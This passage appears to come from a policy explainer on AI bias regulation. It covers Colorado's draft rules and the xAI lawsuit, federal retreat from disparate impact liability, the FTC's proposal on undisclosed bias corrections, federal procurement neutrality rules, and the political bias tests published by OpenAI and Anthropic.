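The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. He published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. The main argument was about when a tool "materially influences" a decision, because the law applies only then. The definition requires the tool's output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome.

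Under the October draft, officials would presume that a tool's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. If a recruiter rejected a candidate after reading her CV and a low score from a tool, the employer would be covered unless it could show, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information.

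Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that it would penalise accuracy, because a good tool and a good recruiter will often agree. The Chamber wanted the test to depend on whether a person with real authority had reviewed the case independently.

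The objection is right about causation, but an employer can rebut a presumption and holds the evidence needed to do so. Without one, employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied, as they do in New York.

The Chamber made several other requests:

- The rules should take effect no earlier than 12 months after publication, or at least in stages.
- Companies should disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each data broker or court.
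- People who ask for their data should see the kinds of information behind a score, but not the score.
- Companies should have 45 days, not 15, to say who else holds a person's data, and should have to name only their direct supplier.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also asked for more time. The attorney general had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber pointed out that the promise does not bind him.

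By contrast, the digital rights group EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the attorney general in July to use the rules to close loopholes in the law. In October EPIC called the draft rules a positive step, but warned that companies could use parts of them to avoid responsibility for harm. Even strict rules could not restore the duty to prevent discrimination, because the law they implement no longer contains it.

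The lawsuit is still open. xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after the rules' final adoption, and the court record showed no request by mid-November. The order against enforcement is not limited to xAI, so the law may take effect in January while the attorney general cannot enforce it against anyone. People can still sue under older discrimination laws. xAI would need to revise its case, since the provisions it challenged most strongly are no longer in the law.

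### Federal retreat from disparate impact

The Justice Department's position in Colorado follows from Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, on the grounds that this liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. It directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and began the repeal of regulations that rely on the doctrine.

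An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants such as Derek Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and the age discrimination law. Regulations are easier to change. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including police forces and state benefit agencies. For decades, the Justice Department's regulations extended the ban to methods with a discriminatory effect. In December 2025, the department removed that provision without first inviting public comment.

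The change matters more than it would under Title VII, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over discriminatory effects under Title VI regulations, which left only the government to enforce that part of the rules. If a police force funded by the Justice Department uses facial recognition that falsely matches Black people more often than others, a Title VI case against it would now have to prove intentional discrimination. Other federal departments have their own Title VI regulations, which the rule did not amend.

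The White House also changed what federal agencies must check in their own AI systems. A March 2024 memorandum from its Office of Management and Budget, M-24-10, had required agencies to test whether AI that affected people's rights produced significant disparities between demographic groups. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and consider abandoning a system if they could not reduce them.

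M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must still test a system before use, write an impact assessment that addresses civil rights, monitor the system for possible violations of civil rights law, and give people a way to appeal. But M-25-21 does not expressly require them to compare results by group. An agency could test a fraud model like Amsterdam's for overall accuracy and never learn that it wrongly flagged migrants more often.

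This omission is awkward even for supporters of anti-classification. The first sign that a system secretly relied on race would often be a gap in its results, so an agency that stops looking for gaps may also miss the intentional discrimination that everyone agrees is illegal.

### When correcting bias becomes deception

Under another federal proposal, some corrections for bias could count as deceiving customers. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC published its proposed policy in July 2026. It would pursue companies that steer their AI systems towards undisclosed objectives instead of those users request or reasonably expect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Spencer Fane's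 *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that this would apply even if the undisclosed objective was to comply with discrimination law.

If a company adjusts a lending model to narrow a racial gap and sells it to banks without telling them, a bank that wanted only the best prediction of default could reasonably feel misled. But the proposal depends on knowing which output is truthful. In the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, predicting a measure of illness instead of cost would have changed the results by race and made them more truthful about what users cared about.

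The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the commission has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. EFF also feared that vague rules would let officials informally pressure developers.

Its first objection closely resembles xAI's complaint against Colorado. Anyone who thinks a model's outputs are protected speech when a state tries to prevent discrimination has to explain why the FTC may police them for accuracy. The FTC's best reply is that the Constitution gives little protection to deceptive commercial claims. That reply applies better to a false statement about how a product works than to the product's answer to a political question.

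### Political slant

People who call a chatbot biased towards one political party are objecting to what it says about public questions. Fairness metrics measure a different kind of bias by comparing how a system treats groups of people. A model could describe both parties' tax plans impartially and still rank women's CVs below men's.

Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, addresses this second kind of bias in language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking", which means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which means that a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless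 the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, turns these principles into contract terms. A vendor must normally supply:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, its training, its limits and its test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that needs more information can ask about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), content filters, changes made by other companies, and the methods and results of bias tests. Vendors generally do not have to hand over the model's weights. An agency can end a contract if the vendor breaks the principles, and under the executive order the vendor would pay for removing the system.

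Memorandum M-26-04 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause that included the two principles. Their application is still at an early stage, because the clause states what vendors must promise but not how an agency would judge a disputed answer. Like New York's hiring law, the memorandum requires information but sets no minimum score for products.

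### Measuring even-handedness

Two developers have published tests that a vendor might offer as evidence. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, the researchers wrote five versions that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
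- covering only one side
- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

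That last figure has the same weakness as a false positive share, because its denominator includes answers that were very unlikely to be biased. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, code and homework. If one answer in 1,000 were political, a bias rate of 0.01 per cent across all answers would mean that 10 per cent of the political ones were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of work from opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally thorough and engaged. It separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

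| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic also used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, which could favour models that write as it does. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, the two graders agreed 92 per cent of the time, more often than human graders agreed with one another (85 per cent). This agreement makes a bias unique to one grader less likely, but two models trained on similar text could share a bias.

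A deeper objection is that neutrality needs a baseline. Someone has to choose the topics, decide which two positions count as opposing sides, and leave out the rest. Anthropic's test looks at American politics, where "both sides" usually means the two main parties. A libertarian or a socialist might find the same answers slanted in a way the test cannot detect. The executive order also has a baseline, since the only example of dogma in its neutrality principle is one that conservatives oppose.

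Equal treatment can also conflict with truth, because equal results for two political sides are a sign of fairness only if the evidence supports both equally well. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim, a model that writes two equally enthusiastic essays would pass a test of even-handedness but mislead the readers of one essay. An accurate model would challenge the false claim and score lower. Demographic parity has the same problem when base rates differ.

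Paired tests still catch plain inconsistency, such as a model that writes a joke about one party's leader but refuses to write one about the other's. People can recognise that fault without agreeing on where the political centre is. The tests are least useful on questions where the parties dispute the facts. On those questions, a federal purchasing official who must apply both principles will have to decide whether a one-sided answer is biased or correct.
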